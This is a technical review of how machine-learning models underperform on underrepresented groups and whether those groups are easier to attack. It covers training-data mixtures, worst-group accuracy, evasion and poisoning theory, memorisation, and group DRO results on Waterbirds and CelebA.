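# Underrepresented populations in machine learning: out-of-distribution performance and adversarial vulnerability

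## What it means for a group to be underrepresented and open to attack

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, engineers collect many X-rays, label each one (enlarged or not), and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. The labelled examples are the training data, and the finished program is the model. Its accuracy is the fraction of new X-rays it gets right.

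How well a model works for a person depends partly on whether the training data contained people like them. A group is a part of the population with a shared trait, such as age, race, language or anatomy; many papers call it a "subpopulation". A group's training share is the fraction of the training data that comes from it. The group is underrepresented when its training share is well below its share of the people the model serves, or when it supplies too few examples to learn from. Models often do worse for such groups. Some researchers go further and argue that these groups are also easier to attack, meaning that an attacker can make the model fail for them with less effort. This second claim needs its own evidence because it doesn't follow from the first.

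### Training data as a mixture

The standard description treats the training data as a mixture of groups. Let P₁ stand for the examples that group 1 tends to produce (which inputs, and which labels go with them), P₂ for those of group 2, and so on up to the last group, k. Then

training data = r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + … + rₖPₖ, with r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ = 1,

where each r is a training share and none is negative. The people who meet the finished model form a second mixture of the same groups, with shares s₁ to sₖ that may be quite different. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, used this description to organise ten datasets that test models under realistic changes between training and use.

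For a small group, it matters both how its r compares with its s and how many examples r amounts to. One per cent of 200,000 X-rays is 2,000 images, which may be plenty, but one per cent of 1,000 is only ten.

Unequal mixes of groups can work about as well as equal shares. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the theoretical accuracy of a simple model under 117,649 different mixes of four groups, assuming that each group's inputs follow a bell curve. They averaged accuracy over the four groups, weighting each equally. Equal shares scored 0.921, and the top tenth of mixes, which included thousands of unequal ones, all scored at least 0.918. A group's small share is a reason to check its accuracy, but is not enough to predict the result.

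### Rare, different and absent groups

A group can be poorly served by its training data in three ways, which call for different remedies.

A group may be present but rare. Its r is small but above zero, and the same rule for getting from input to label would work for every group, but the model has seen few examples from this one. When all the groups appear in training but their proportions change in use, researchers call this subpopulation shift. One of the datasets that Koh and colleagues assembled consists of satellite photographs, with the same regions of the world in the training and test sets. A model that identified land use from these photographs scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

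Or the group's features may relate to the label differently. A long pause is usually a good sign that a speaker has finished, but *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) points out that speech software relying on it cuts off people who pause in mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. Suppose that a certain blood-test result goes with a 10% risk of disease in the majority and a 40% risk in a group that makes up 5% of the total, that the result is equally common in both, and that the model has no information about who belongs to which. Because most examples come from the majority, the best single estimate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%, which is nearly right for the majority but far too low for the group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of difference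 outcome shift, and shows that a model can be expected to improve in such cases if it also receives group membership as an input.

A milder version of the problem arises when a single rule would work well for every group but the model has learned a shortcut. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard example, a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds. The classifier could work for every group by looking at the bird, but nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs have water behind them, so it may come to rely on the background and misjudge a waterbird standing on land. The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds for most training examples but fails for some groups.

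Finally, the group may be absent from the training data, with r equal to zero and s above zero. A common case is a hospital that contributed no patients. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls such gaps holes in the training set and gives the example of a collection of cat and dog photographs that lacks certain breeds. An ordinary classifier still returns an answer for a missing breed, which may be right if the breed looks enough like the others.

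Only an absent group is out-of-distribution in the strict sense, since its members come from a distribution that was not part of the training mixture. Yet researchers use the term for all three cases, with some justification, because the broadest definition covers any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use, including a change in group shares. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts that definition and warns that the label alone does not specify what has changed. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term for classes absent from the training data, while others include new styles and contexts.

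A very rare group may also count as out-of-distribution for a practical reason, because a model may learn no more from ten examples among a million than from none. Koh and colleagues treat a group with a very low frequency as a hybrid case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts a region of inputs as out-of-distribution for a model if the training data there were insufficient or the model failed to learn from them. Anomaly-detection software can likewise flag members of a rare group as outliers. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a set of face photographs in which African Americans made up under 15% of the data but accounted for many of the faces that the software flagged as outliers.

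Using "underrepresented" loosely does some harm, because different cases need different remedies. Engineers can give more weight to examples from a rare group, but an absent group has no examples to weight. When the features relate to the label differently across groups, giving one group more weight may lower accuracy for another.

### How an average conceals a group

Take a model that is right for 97% of the people in a majority that makes up 95% of the population, and for 70% of the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is

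0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 70% = 95.65%.

Among 10,000 people, the model makes 285 mistakes on the 9,500 in the majority and 150 on the 500 in the small group, so more than a third of the errors fall on 5% of the people. Someone who sees only the overall accuracy, about 95.7%, would think the model nearly as good as one that reaches 97% for everybody.

The same arithmetic applies when the mix of users changes. If the small group grows from 5% to 30% of users, overall accuracy falls to 88.9%, even though the model is the same. The fall equals the change in share times the accuracy gap between the groups, 0.25 × 27 = 6.75 points. With no gap, overall accuracy would not fall, and *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives this result for any number of groups.

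For this reason, many papers report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst, which is 70% in the example. This figure depends on which groups the researchers check. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and found an overall accuracy of 0.87. Across groups defined by recorded traits such as sex, age, race and type of image, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to about 0.95. They then used an algorithm to sort the X-rays into 15 clusters by visual features and the model's outputs, and accuracy in the worst cluster was 0.61. Part of the variation between clusters reflects how common enlarged hearts were in each (from 8% to 61%), but measures that do not depend on this also varied widely.

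Nobody can check every group, since just ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) treats exhaustive coverage as infeasible. Many developers do not publish even the obvious breakdowns. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity.

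### Two kinds of attack

An attacker can alter the inputs a model receives after training, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls evasion. An attacker can also alter the data a model learns from, either before or during training, which NIST calls poisoning.

Evasion relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. For example, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can make a car's software misread it, even though a driver can still read it. Formally, for a model F and an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that F(x + δ) ≠ y. Without the limit, the attacker could replace the stop sign with a different sign.

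A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. An input's boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to it that would change the model's answer. If a lender's model approves applicants with a credit score of 600 or more and rejects the rest, someone with a score of 605 is much closer to the boundary than someone with 720.

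Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy when an attacker may change every input within the limit. Suppose the lender's model decides 90 of 100 applications correctly, but an attacker who can shift any score by up to 20 points can reverse 25 of those 90 decisions. The model's standard accuracy is 90%, and its robust accuracy at that limit is 65%. *It Is All About Data* (2023) explains the distinction in similar terms.

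Comparing groups by robust accuracy can be misleading, because inputs that the model already gets wrong count against it before any attack. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 97% to 67% in a majority group and from 70% to 50% in a small group. The small group has the lower robust accuracy, but the attack reversed 31% of the correct answers in the majority and 29% in the small group. Measured by the share of correct answers reversed, the small group was, if anything, slightly harder to attack.

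Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker has chosen. Many spam filters learn from user reports, so someone who reports hundreds of a rival shop's newsletters as spam is poisoning the filter. An attacker may want to lower accuracy for everyone or to change the answer on one particular input. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) deals with group poisoning, an intermediate case in which the attacker tries to raise the error rate of one group. For instance, falsely reporting ordinary mail written in Welsh as spam could teach a filter to block Welsh mail but not English mail.

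Such an attack is hard to notice because a small group has little effect on average accuracy. If a group makes up 5% of the data, doubling its error rate from 30% to 60% lowers overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents a poisoning method designed to do this kind of damage. The method made four types of model less fair while maintaining their overall performance.

An attack can harm someone other than the person whose data the attacker alters. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or impersonate someone else. If such frames work better on the faces of one group, members of that group might evade surveillance more easily, and they might also be easier to impersonate.

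### Three claims and the evidence for them

The argument that underrepresented groups are more open to attack combines three claims:

1. **Accuracy.** With no attacker present, models are less accurate on underrepresented groups.
2. **Altered inputs.** An attacker can change the model's answer with smaller alterations when the input comes from an underrepresented group. (Researchers call a difference between groups in boundary distance "robustness bias".)
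3. **Poisoned data.** An attacker needs fewer corrupted training examples to harm an underrepresented group, or does more harm with the same number.

Any of these can hold without the others. In the worst cluster that Bissoto and colleagues found, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, healthy or not, and gave unusually high scores. It was often wrong, but inputs with such high scores may well lie far from the decision boundary, where small alterations are unlikely to change the prediction. In a poisoning attack, a few dozen false examples might outweigh the real ones in a group that has only a few dozen, though a group on which the model already performs poorly has less accuracy to lose.

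*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews how efforts to make AI fair, private and robust interfere with one another. In one example, fairness methods that increase the influence of underrepresented groups on a model can thereby leave those groups more exposed to adversarial examples. Cresswell attributes this exposure to the fairness methods and does not claim that having a small share of the training data is enough to make a group easier to attack.

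Evidence for or against these claims comes from theory, experiments and audits. Theory can prove that a group's small share of the data leads to a certain result under stated assumptions, such as the bell-curve distributions Pan and colleagues use, but not that real faces or voices meet those assumptions. Experiments can vary a group's share while holding everything else fixed, so they provide the best evidence about causes, but most use small models and standard datasets. Audits measure finished systems, including ones people rely on, and can show that a gap exists.

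It is much harder to tell from an audit why the gap exists. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently on groups whose members differ. Suppose everyone in one group has a 10% risk of some disease and everyone in another has a 40% risk. A model that estimates these risks exactly and must predict yes or no will predict no for everyone, so it will be right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. More training data from the second group would not close that gap.

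## Theory: why small groups can be learned worse and attacked more cheaply

Theorists have worked out five ways in which a small share of the training data could cause the gaps that audits find. A model may learn a small group less accurately because training minimises average error, to which the group contributes little, and because the model may have to memorise rare cases one at a time. The group may also be easier to attack because the decision boundary may lie closer to rare cases, because the model may need more examples to withstand altered inputs than the group supplies, and because a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of a small group's data. Each explanation holds only under certain conditions, which many real groups don't meet.

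### Average loss weights a group by its share

Training needs a number for how wrong each answer is, which engineers call the loss. The usual procedure adjusts the model until the average loss over all the training examples is as small as it can make it. If L₁ is the average loss on group 1, L₂ the average loss on group 2, and so on, then for a mixture with training shares r₁ to rₖ

average loss = r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ + … + rₖLₖ.

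Each group's loss therefore counts in proportion to its training share. For example, a majority might have 95% of the examples and a small group 5%, with the error rate as the loss. A change to the model that cuts the majority's error rate by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points. If the same change raises the small group's error rate by 18 points, it adds only 0.90 points to the average, so the change still counts as an improvement.

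The groups' shares of the data matter only when no single version of the model has the lowest possible loss on every group. This happens when the same input calls for different answers in different groups, as with the blood test described earlier, or when the model is too simple to fit them all. Otherwise, the version that is best for every group also has the lowest average loss, whatever the shares.

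*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case where the model is too simple. Suppose each person has a single test score, and half of all people are positive, with scores in a bell curve around 3 (standard deviation 1). Most negative people score around −3, but a tenth of them, or 5% of everyone, form a rare group that scores around 9. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it cannot answer "positive" in the middle and "negative" at both ends. It has to misclassify one of the three clusters. Misclassifying the rare group causes errors in 5% of all cases, compared with 45% for the other negatives and 50% for the positives.

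The linear method that Bolatov and colleagues studied puts its cut-off at 0.6 in this example. By their formula, its overall error is only 5.4%, but it misclassifies practically every member of the rare group. A model that fits a separate bell curve to the rare group misclassifies only about 0.4% of that group. Even if the clusters are moved further apart, the linear method's overall error stays at about the rare group's share of the population. As the group gets rarer, the difference in overall error between the two models shrinks, but only because there are fewer members of the group to count, so the group doesn't benefit.

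A flexible model can also learn a small group poorly. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* includes a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts a new row's label by a weighted vote among the labelled rows it is given. Two large groups each supplied 45% of the labelled rows and two small groups 5% each. Rows from the same group carried 97% of the voting weight for a typical new row from a large group but only 23% for one from a small group, so rows from other groups could outvote them. Accuracy averaged about 66% over the four groups but was about 31% in the worst one.

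The researchers then used an algorithm to estimate groups from the data, and retrained 0.016% of the model's parameters to lower the loss on whichever groups did worst. The typical own-group weight for small-group rows rose from 23% to 56%, and accuracy in the worst group improved. The labelled rows stayed the same, so a lack of examples cannot have been the whole problem.

### Rare cases must be memorised

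Giving a group more weight does not help if the data contain almost no examples of it. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asked how well any learning method can do when the data contain a few common groups and many rare ones. These groups are much narrower than an age band or a language, and one might consist of photographs of a single bird species seen from below. In Feldman's model, every group has one correct label, which may be hard to guess from the labels of other groups, and the learner does not know in advance how common each group is.

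One of Feldman's illustrations shows why this is a problem. The training set has n = 10,000 examples. Half of all cases come from 5,000 groups that each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half come from 50 million groups that each have a frequency of 1 in 100 million. A typical training set contains exactly one example from about 1,840 of the more common groups, and exactly one from about 5,000 of the rarer groups, whose members are outliers. It therefore has about 6,840 singletons, which are the only examples from their group in the training set.

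The labels of the first 1,840 are well worth learning, because those groups will supply 1,840 × 1/10,000, or 18.4%, of future cases. The groups behind the 5,000 outliers will supply only 0.005%, so their labels are practically useless. But the learner has seen each of these groups only once and cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it has to memorise all the singletons to be right about the useful ones.

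To state this in general, let α be the frequency of a group and E an average over the frequencies that groups may have. The expected frequency of a group that appears exactly once among n examples is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a group of frequency α turns up exactly once, and the extra α in the numerator turns the ratio into an average frequency. Feldman proved that for every learning method

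expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong).

In the illustration, τ₁ is about 0.27/n, because 27% of the singletons come from groups of frequency 1/n. Feldman also worked out a more realistic case, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 such groups, 50,000 examples and ten possible labels, about 17% of the examples are singletons. The best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit the singletons does about 7 percentage points worse.

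The result depends on some groups having frequencies near 1/n. Without them, every group is either common enough to appear many times or too rare to matter much, and Feldman proved that ignoring singletons then barely increases error.

Feldman defines memorisation of an example as the probability that the trained model labels it correctly when it was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. A difference near 100 percentage points means that the model gets the label right only because that example was in the training data.

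In this theory, a model can also do worse on a broad group, such as speakers of one language, just because the group is small. Feldman compared two broad groups, each made up of 5,000 fine-grained groups with the same pattern of frequencies. One supplied 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. The lowest achievable error is 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller. Limiting memorisation to 50 points per example, as some privacy protections do, raises the error by another 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. Variety has a similar effect. For a broad group with 50,000 examples but 25,000 fine-grained groups, the lowest achievable error is 10.7%, almost as high as for the group with 10,000 examples.

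Memorisation matters in this way only if two conditions hold. The first is that memorising one example must change the model's answers for the rest of its group. If each group forms a tight cluster, this holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Feldman proved it for certain linear classifiers too, when inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples and the groups point in sufficiently different directions. Feldman considered it likely for neural networks but did not prove it.

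The other condition is that the model can't already infer the answer from the rest of the data. A model trained on thousands of cats may recognise a cat with an unusual coat without having memorised one like it. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved a stronger result by assuming that groups are independent, meaning that examples of one carry no information about another. In the problems they constructed, an accurate model has to encode nearly everything about many of its singletons, including details that are useless for the task. They called independence a significant simplification for language and images, but expected a weaker version of the result to hold without it. Both theories apply less as more of what a model learns from the majority transfers to a small group.

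### Feldman and Zhang's test on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real neural networks depend on single examples in this way. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it. Retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. They used the differences to estimate how far each training image was memorised and how much it helped on each test image. The data came from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

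If the theory is right, memorising a particular training image should often help the network classify a particular test image correctly. Feldman and Zhang counted such pairs when both images had the same label, the memorisation estimate was at least 25 points, and including the training image in the training set raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image.

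They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and trained new networks. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% on all test images, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images in the pairs. The second drop is partly a result of selection, since Feldman and Zhang had picked those images for their sensitivity to the removal. The small loss on the other test images is more informative. The 888 images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, which suggests that most of the memorised images helped only with a few similar cases.

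Some of the pairs reflect how people collected the images. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were separate photographs that looked alike. The weak result on MNIST also fits the theory, because digits vary little and each has many examples.

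The groups in this test are clusters of similar pictures, and nobody has shown that they correspond to demographic groups. Feldman and Zhang inferred from their results that limiting memorisation will harm underrepresented groups more than others. The experiment supports the mechanism behind that inference but did not measure accuracy for any demographic group.

### Distance from the decision boundary

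In their review *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) concluded that memorising unusual but valid examples improves accuracy and fairness but weakens resistance to adversarial examples. One possible reason is that when a lone example is surrounded by cases with a different label, the model can assign its label only to a small region around it, so a small change to the input is enough to leave that region.

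A one-dimensional example shows how rarity alone can bring the boundary closer. Let a common class have scores in a bell curve around −2 and a rare class have scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The rare class makes up 5% of cases. If the classes were equally common, the best boundary would be at 0, halfway between them. With these shares, the boundary that makes the fewest mistakes is the point where a case is equally likely to belong to either class:

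0.95 × (height of the common curve) = 0.05 × (height of the rare curve).

Taking logarithms gives 4x = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, so x = 0.74. The boundary has moved towards the rare class and is now 1.26 from that class's centre and 2.74 from the common class's centre. If an attacker can shift any score by up to 0.5, every correctly classified case within 0.5 of the boundary can also be turned into an error.

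Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, solved this problem for any class shares and any number of dimensions. With centres at −m and m, a rare-class share of π and shifts of up to ε (smaller than m), the boundary with the fewest errors under attack is at

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(m − ε)).

The formula holds because letting an attacker shift inputs by ε has the same effect on errors as moving each class's centre ε closer to the other. In the example, minimising average error under attack therefore means moving the boundary from 0.74 to 0.98, even further towards the rare class. The error rates for the three boundaries are as follows.

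| Boundary | Rare class, no attack | Common class, no attack | Rare class, shifts up to 0.5 | Common class, shifts up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halfway) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.74 (fewest errors without an attack) | 10.3% | 0.3% | 22.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.98 (fewest errors under attack) | 15.4% | 0.1% | 30.2% | 0.7% |

With the boundary at 0.74, the attack reverses about 13% of the correct answers in the rare class and about 1% in the common class. The rare class is easier to attack by this measure too, so its high error under attack does not come only from its high error without one. Moving the boundary to 0.98 lowers the average error under attack from 2.3% to 2.1% but raises it by 8 percentage points in the rare class.

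If the classes are equally common, ln((1 − π)/π) is zero and the best boundary is halfway with or without an attacker. Dobriban and colleagues proved that if the classes are not equally common, no classifier can have both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest error under attack, regardless of data or computing power. In a theorem about adversarial training, Hu and colleagues also attribute part of the gap between classes to imbalance.

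All this concerns a rare class, meaning a rare answer, which is different from a small group. Suppose a small group makes up 5% of the data, half its members belong to each class, and their scores follow the same two bell curves as everyone else's. The best boundary for the whole population is then at 0, and members of the small group are the same average distance from it as other people.

The same effect occurs when a group's correct label is rare among similar inputs. For example, if legitimate Welsh mail closely resembles foreign-language spam in the features a spam filter uses, and most such messages in the training data are spam, the best boundary moves into the legitimate Welsh mail. Conversely, a small group whose members mostly share a label with the large group they resemble may lie well inside that label's region and be harder to attack than average.

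The effect is also weaker when the classes are well separated, because the boundary is closer to the halfway point and every case is further from the boundary. If the centres were at −4 and 4, the boundary would be only 0.37 from the halfway point. The rare class would have an error of about 0.01% without an attack and 0.09% with one that shifts cases by up to 0.5.

### Robust learning can need more data

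The boundary example assumes that the designer knows both bell curves exactly. A real model has to estimate them from examples, and its estimate may be good enough for ordinary use but not against an attacker. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that resisting an attacker can take many more examples than ordinary use does.

They considered two equally common classes whose inputs have d numbers each, such as the brightness values of d pixels. The class centres are negatives of each other, and each pixel carries a weak signal under strong random noise. A single labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner checks whether a new image is more like the example or its negative. The noise in the example affects every pixel, but it mostly cancels out when the learner adds up the evidence from all of them.

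An attacker can stop it from cancelling. Because the learner relies on one noisy example, it gives many pixels the wrong weight. The attacker nudges each pixel slightly in whichever direction does harm given that weight, and thousands of tiny nudges add up to a wrong answer. To prevent this, the learner has to average enough examples to remove most of the noise from its weights. Schmidt and colleagues showed that the number needed grows roughly as

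ε²√d,

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. For a fixed ε, an input with 100 times as many pixels needs about ten times as many examples, while ordinary accuracy still needs only one. No learning method can do much better in this setting, because the lower limit they proved applies to every method and differs from what simple averaging achieves only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of d.

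Their experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used adversarial training to produce a network that classified the training images correctly even under attack. On new images, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% of the time with one. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack kept improving with more training data after ordinary accuracy had stopped improving.

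Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests how a group could have enough examples for good accuracy but too few for robustness, although they did not divide their data into groups. An audit that measured only ordinary accuracy would then find no gap. This can happen only if the model has to learn about the group from the group's own examples, because the proof assumes that the model knows nothing specific about the class centres beyond what it learns from the examples. If a small group has the same centres as the majority, the majority's examples help the model classify that group just as much as the group's own examples do.

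The number of extra examples needed to withstand an attack also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every pixel is either black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for this than for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white needs no more, because rounding undoes small changes. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples the networks needed.

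### Poisoned examples concentrate in a small group

An attacker who corrupts the training data can choose where to put the false examples. Suppose that the data contain a million genuine examples and the attacker adds 500 poisoned ones, which is 0.05% of the whole. If all 500 resemble members of a group with a training share r, their share of that group's data is

500 / (r × 1,000,000 + 500).

Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned examples to one group's data. They would make up 9.1% of the data for a group with a 0.5% share, which has 5,000 genuine examples, but only 0.08% for a group with a 60% share. The attacker would need 60,000 poisoned examples, 120 times as many, to make up 9.1% of the larger group's data.

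Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Their attacker gets control of a randomly chosen fraction α of the training examples, may replace them with anything, and knows both the learning method and the rest of the data. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable answer, such as approving a loan. If the rarer group has a share r, there are learning problems in which the attacker can, at least half the time, increase unfairness by

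α / (2r)

or more without any loss of overall accuracy, up to a maximum of 100 percentage points. If the attacker controls 0.05% of the data and the rarer group has a 0.5% share, the increase is at least 5 percentage points. If the two groups are the same size, the guaranteed increase is only 0.05 points.

In their proof, Konstantinov and Lampert construct two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of case, so that the fair and accurate model for one is unfair for the other. The attacker adds just enough false cases of those kinds to make the training data from both populations look the same. The learner then cannot tell which population the data came from and will choose a bad model for at least one of them. Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker controls the same fraction of it.

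The result describes a worst case, and Konstantinov and Lampert also found learning methods that, given enough data, keep the damage within a constant multiple of α/r. On many problems the damage will be smaller. For instance, a learner free to choose a model that gives everyone the same answer can be perfectly fair under any attack, though such a model is seldom useful. But some measures of fairness concern only the people who deserve a favourable answer, such as applicants who would repay their loans. For these measures, r is replaced by the share of the data that comes from deserving members of the group, which is even smaller.

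A high concentration of poison does not always change the model's answers. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group the most common label in that group's training data. If 55% of the genuine labels in the group of 5,000 are positive, there are 2,750 positives and 2,250 negatives. Adding 500 false negative labels produces a tie, and one more changes the answer for the whole group. If 95% of the genuine labels were positive, the attacker would need more than 4,500 false ones. In a group ten times as large with only 51% positive labels, just over 1,000 would be enough. A small group with a clear pattern can be harder to poison than a much larger one with a weak pattern. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* examines how much group size matters in practice.

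A group with a single training example is the easiest to attack. Feldman showed that when that example's label is more likely to be right than any other label, a learner does best by adopting it, even though it will occasionally adopt a wrong one. An attacker who supplies the only example of a rare group could therefore determine the model's answer for that group with one false label.

Concentrating false examples on a group helps an attacker only if the model's answers for that group depend mainly on examples that resemble it. Jagielski and colleagues use a similar condition to prove that some attacks on a group cannot be defended against. A lender's model with one credit-score cut-off for all applicants does not meet this condition. The cut-off depends on all million examples, so 500 false ones will barely move it, whichever group they resemble. Transfer from the majority can protect a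 small group in the same way, because the attacker's examples then have to outweigh the majority's too.

A more flexible model can classify a small group more accurately but can also make the group easier to attack. The linear classifier that Bolatov and colleagues analysed misclassifies nearly everyone in the rare group, so an attacker can do little further harm there, and a few false examples would hardly move the classifier's cut-off. A model that fits a separate bell curve to the group's own examples classifies almost all of the group correctly. But because it has few examples to fit the curve to, an attacker can move the curve by adding false ones.

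## Experiments on small groups without an attacker

Theory gives reasons why a model might perform poorly on a small group, but it doesn't establish how poorly, or how much adding examples would help. Researchers test this by training models on datasets with known groups, varying the training method or each group's share of the data, and measuring accuracy for each group. Since 2019, much of this work has used two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA.

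### Waterbirds and CelebA

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, which creates the spurious correlation between bird and background described earlier. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups of very unequal size. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

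CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair color and gender were already correlated. The model has to tell blond hair from dark hair, and it can use apparent gender as a shortcut because most of the blond people are women. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on each dataset in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group, which is worse than guessing at random between the two hair colours.

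The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest CelebA group has about 25 times as many training images as the smallest Waterbirds group. The small weight of these groups in the average loss can't be the whole explanation either, because both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in their worst group. That left hardly any loss to reduce. The Waterbirds network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

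Each group in these datasets is defined by both a trait and the correct label. Men appear in about 42% of the CelebA photographs, so they are not underrepresented. The small group is men whose correct label is "blond", and a model can misclassify most of them while doing very well on men overall. The two datasets therefore test what happens when a shortcut fails, and provide only indirect evidence about demographic groups with few examples.

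### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g for a model with parameters θ. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ],

which is the model whose worst group has the lowest loss. The procedure keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights so that they add up to one, and adjusts the model accordingly. Engineers need a group label for every training example, but not for the people who later use the model.

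With standard settings, group DRO helped only partly on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. A large network can get every training example right, and when every group's loss is close to zero, minimizing the largest group loss instead of the average loss makes little difference.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting every training example by penalising large parameters, a form of regularisation. They made the penalty 10,000 times stronger than usual for Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger for CelebA.

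| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

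Under a strong penalty, the network has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. Ordinary training fit the small groups poorly. On Waterbirds, the network correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO. Stopping training early, before the network could fit every example, had much the same effect as the penalty.

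The adjustment in the last row addresses overfitting in small groups, which the penalty reduced but did not eliminate. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with a difference of 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant tuned on held-out data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the small group. With C = 4, accuracy rose in the small groups but fell in the large ones.

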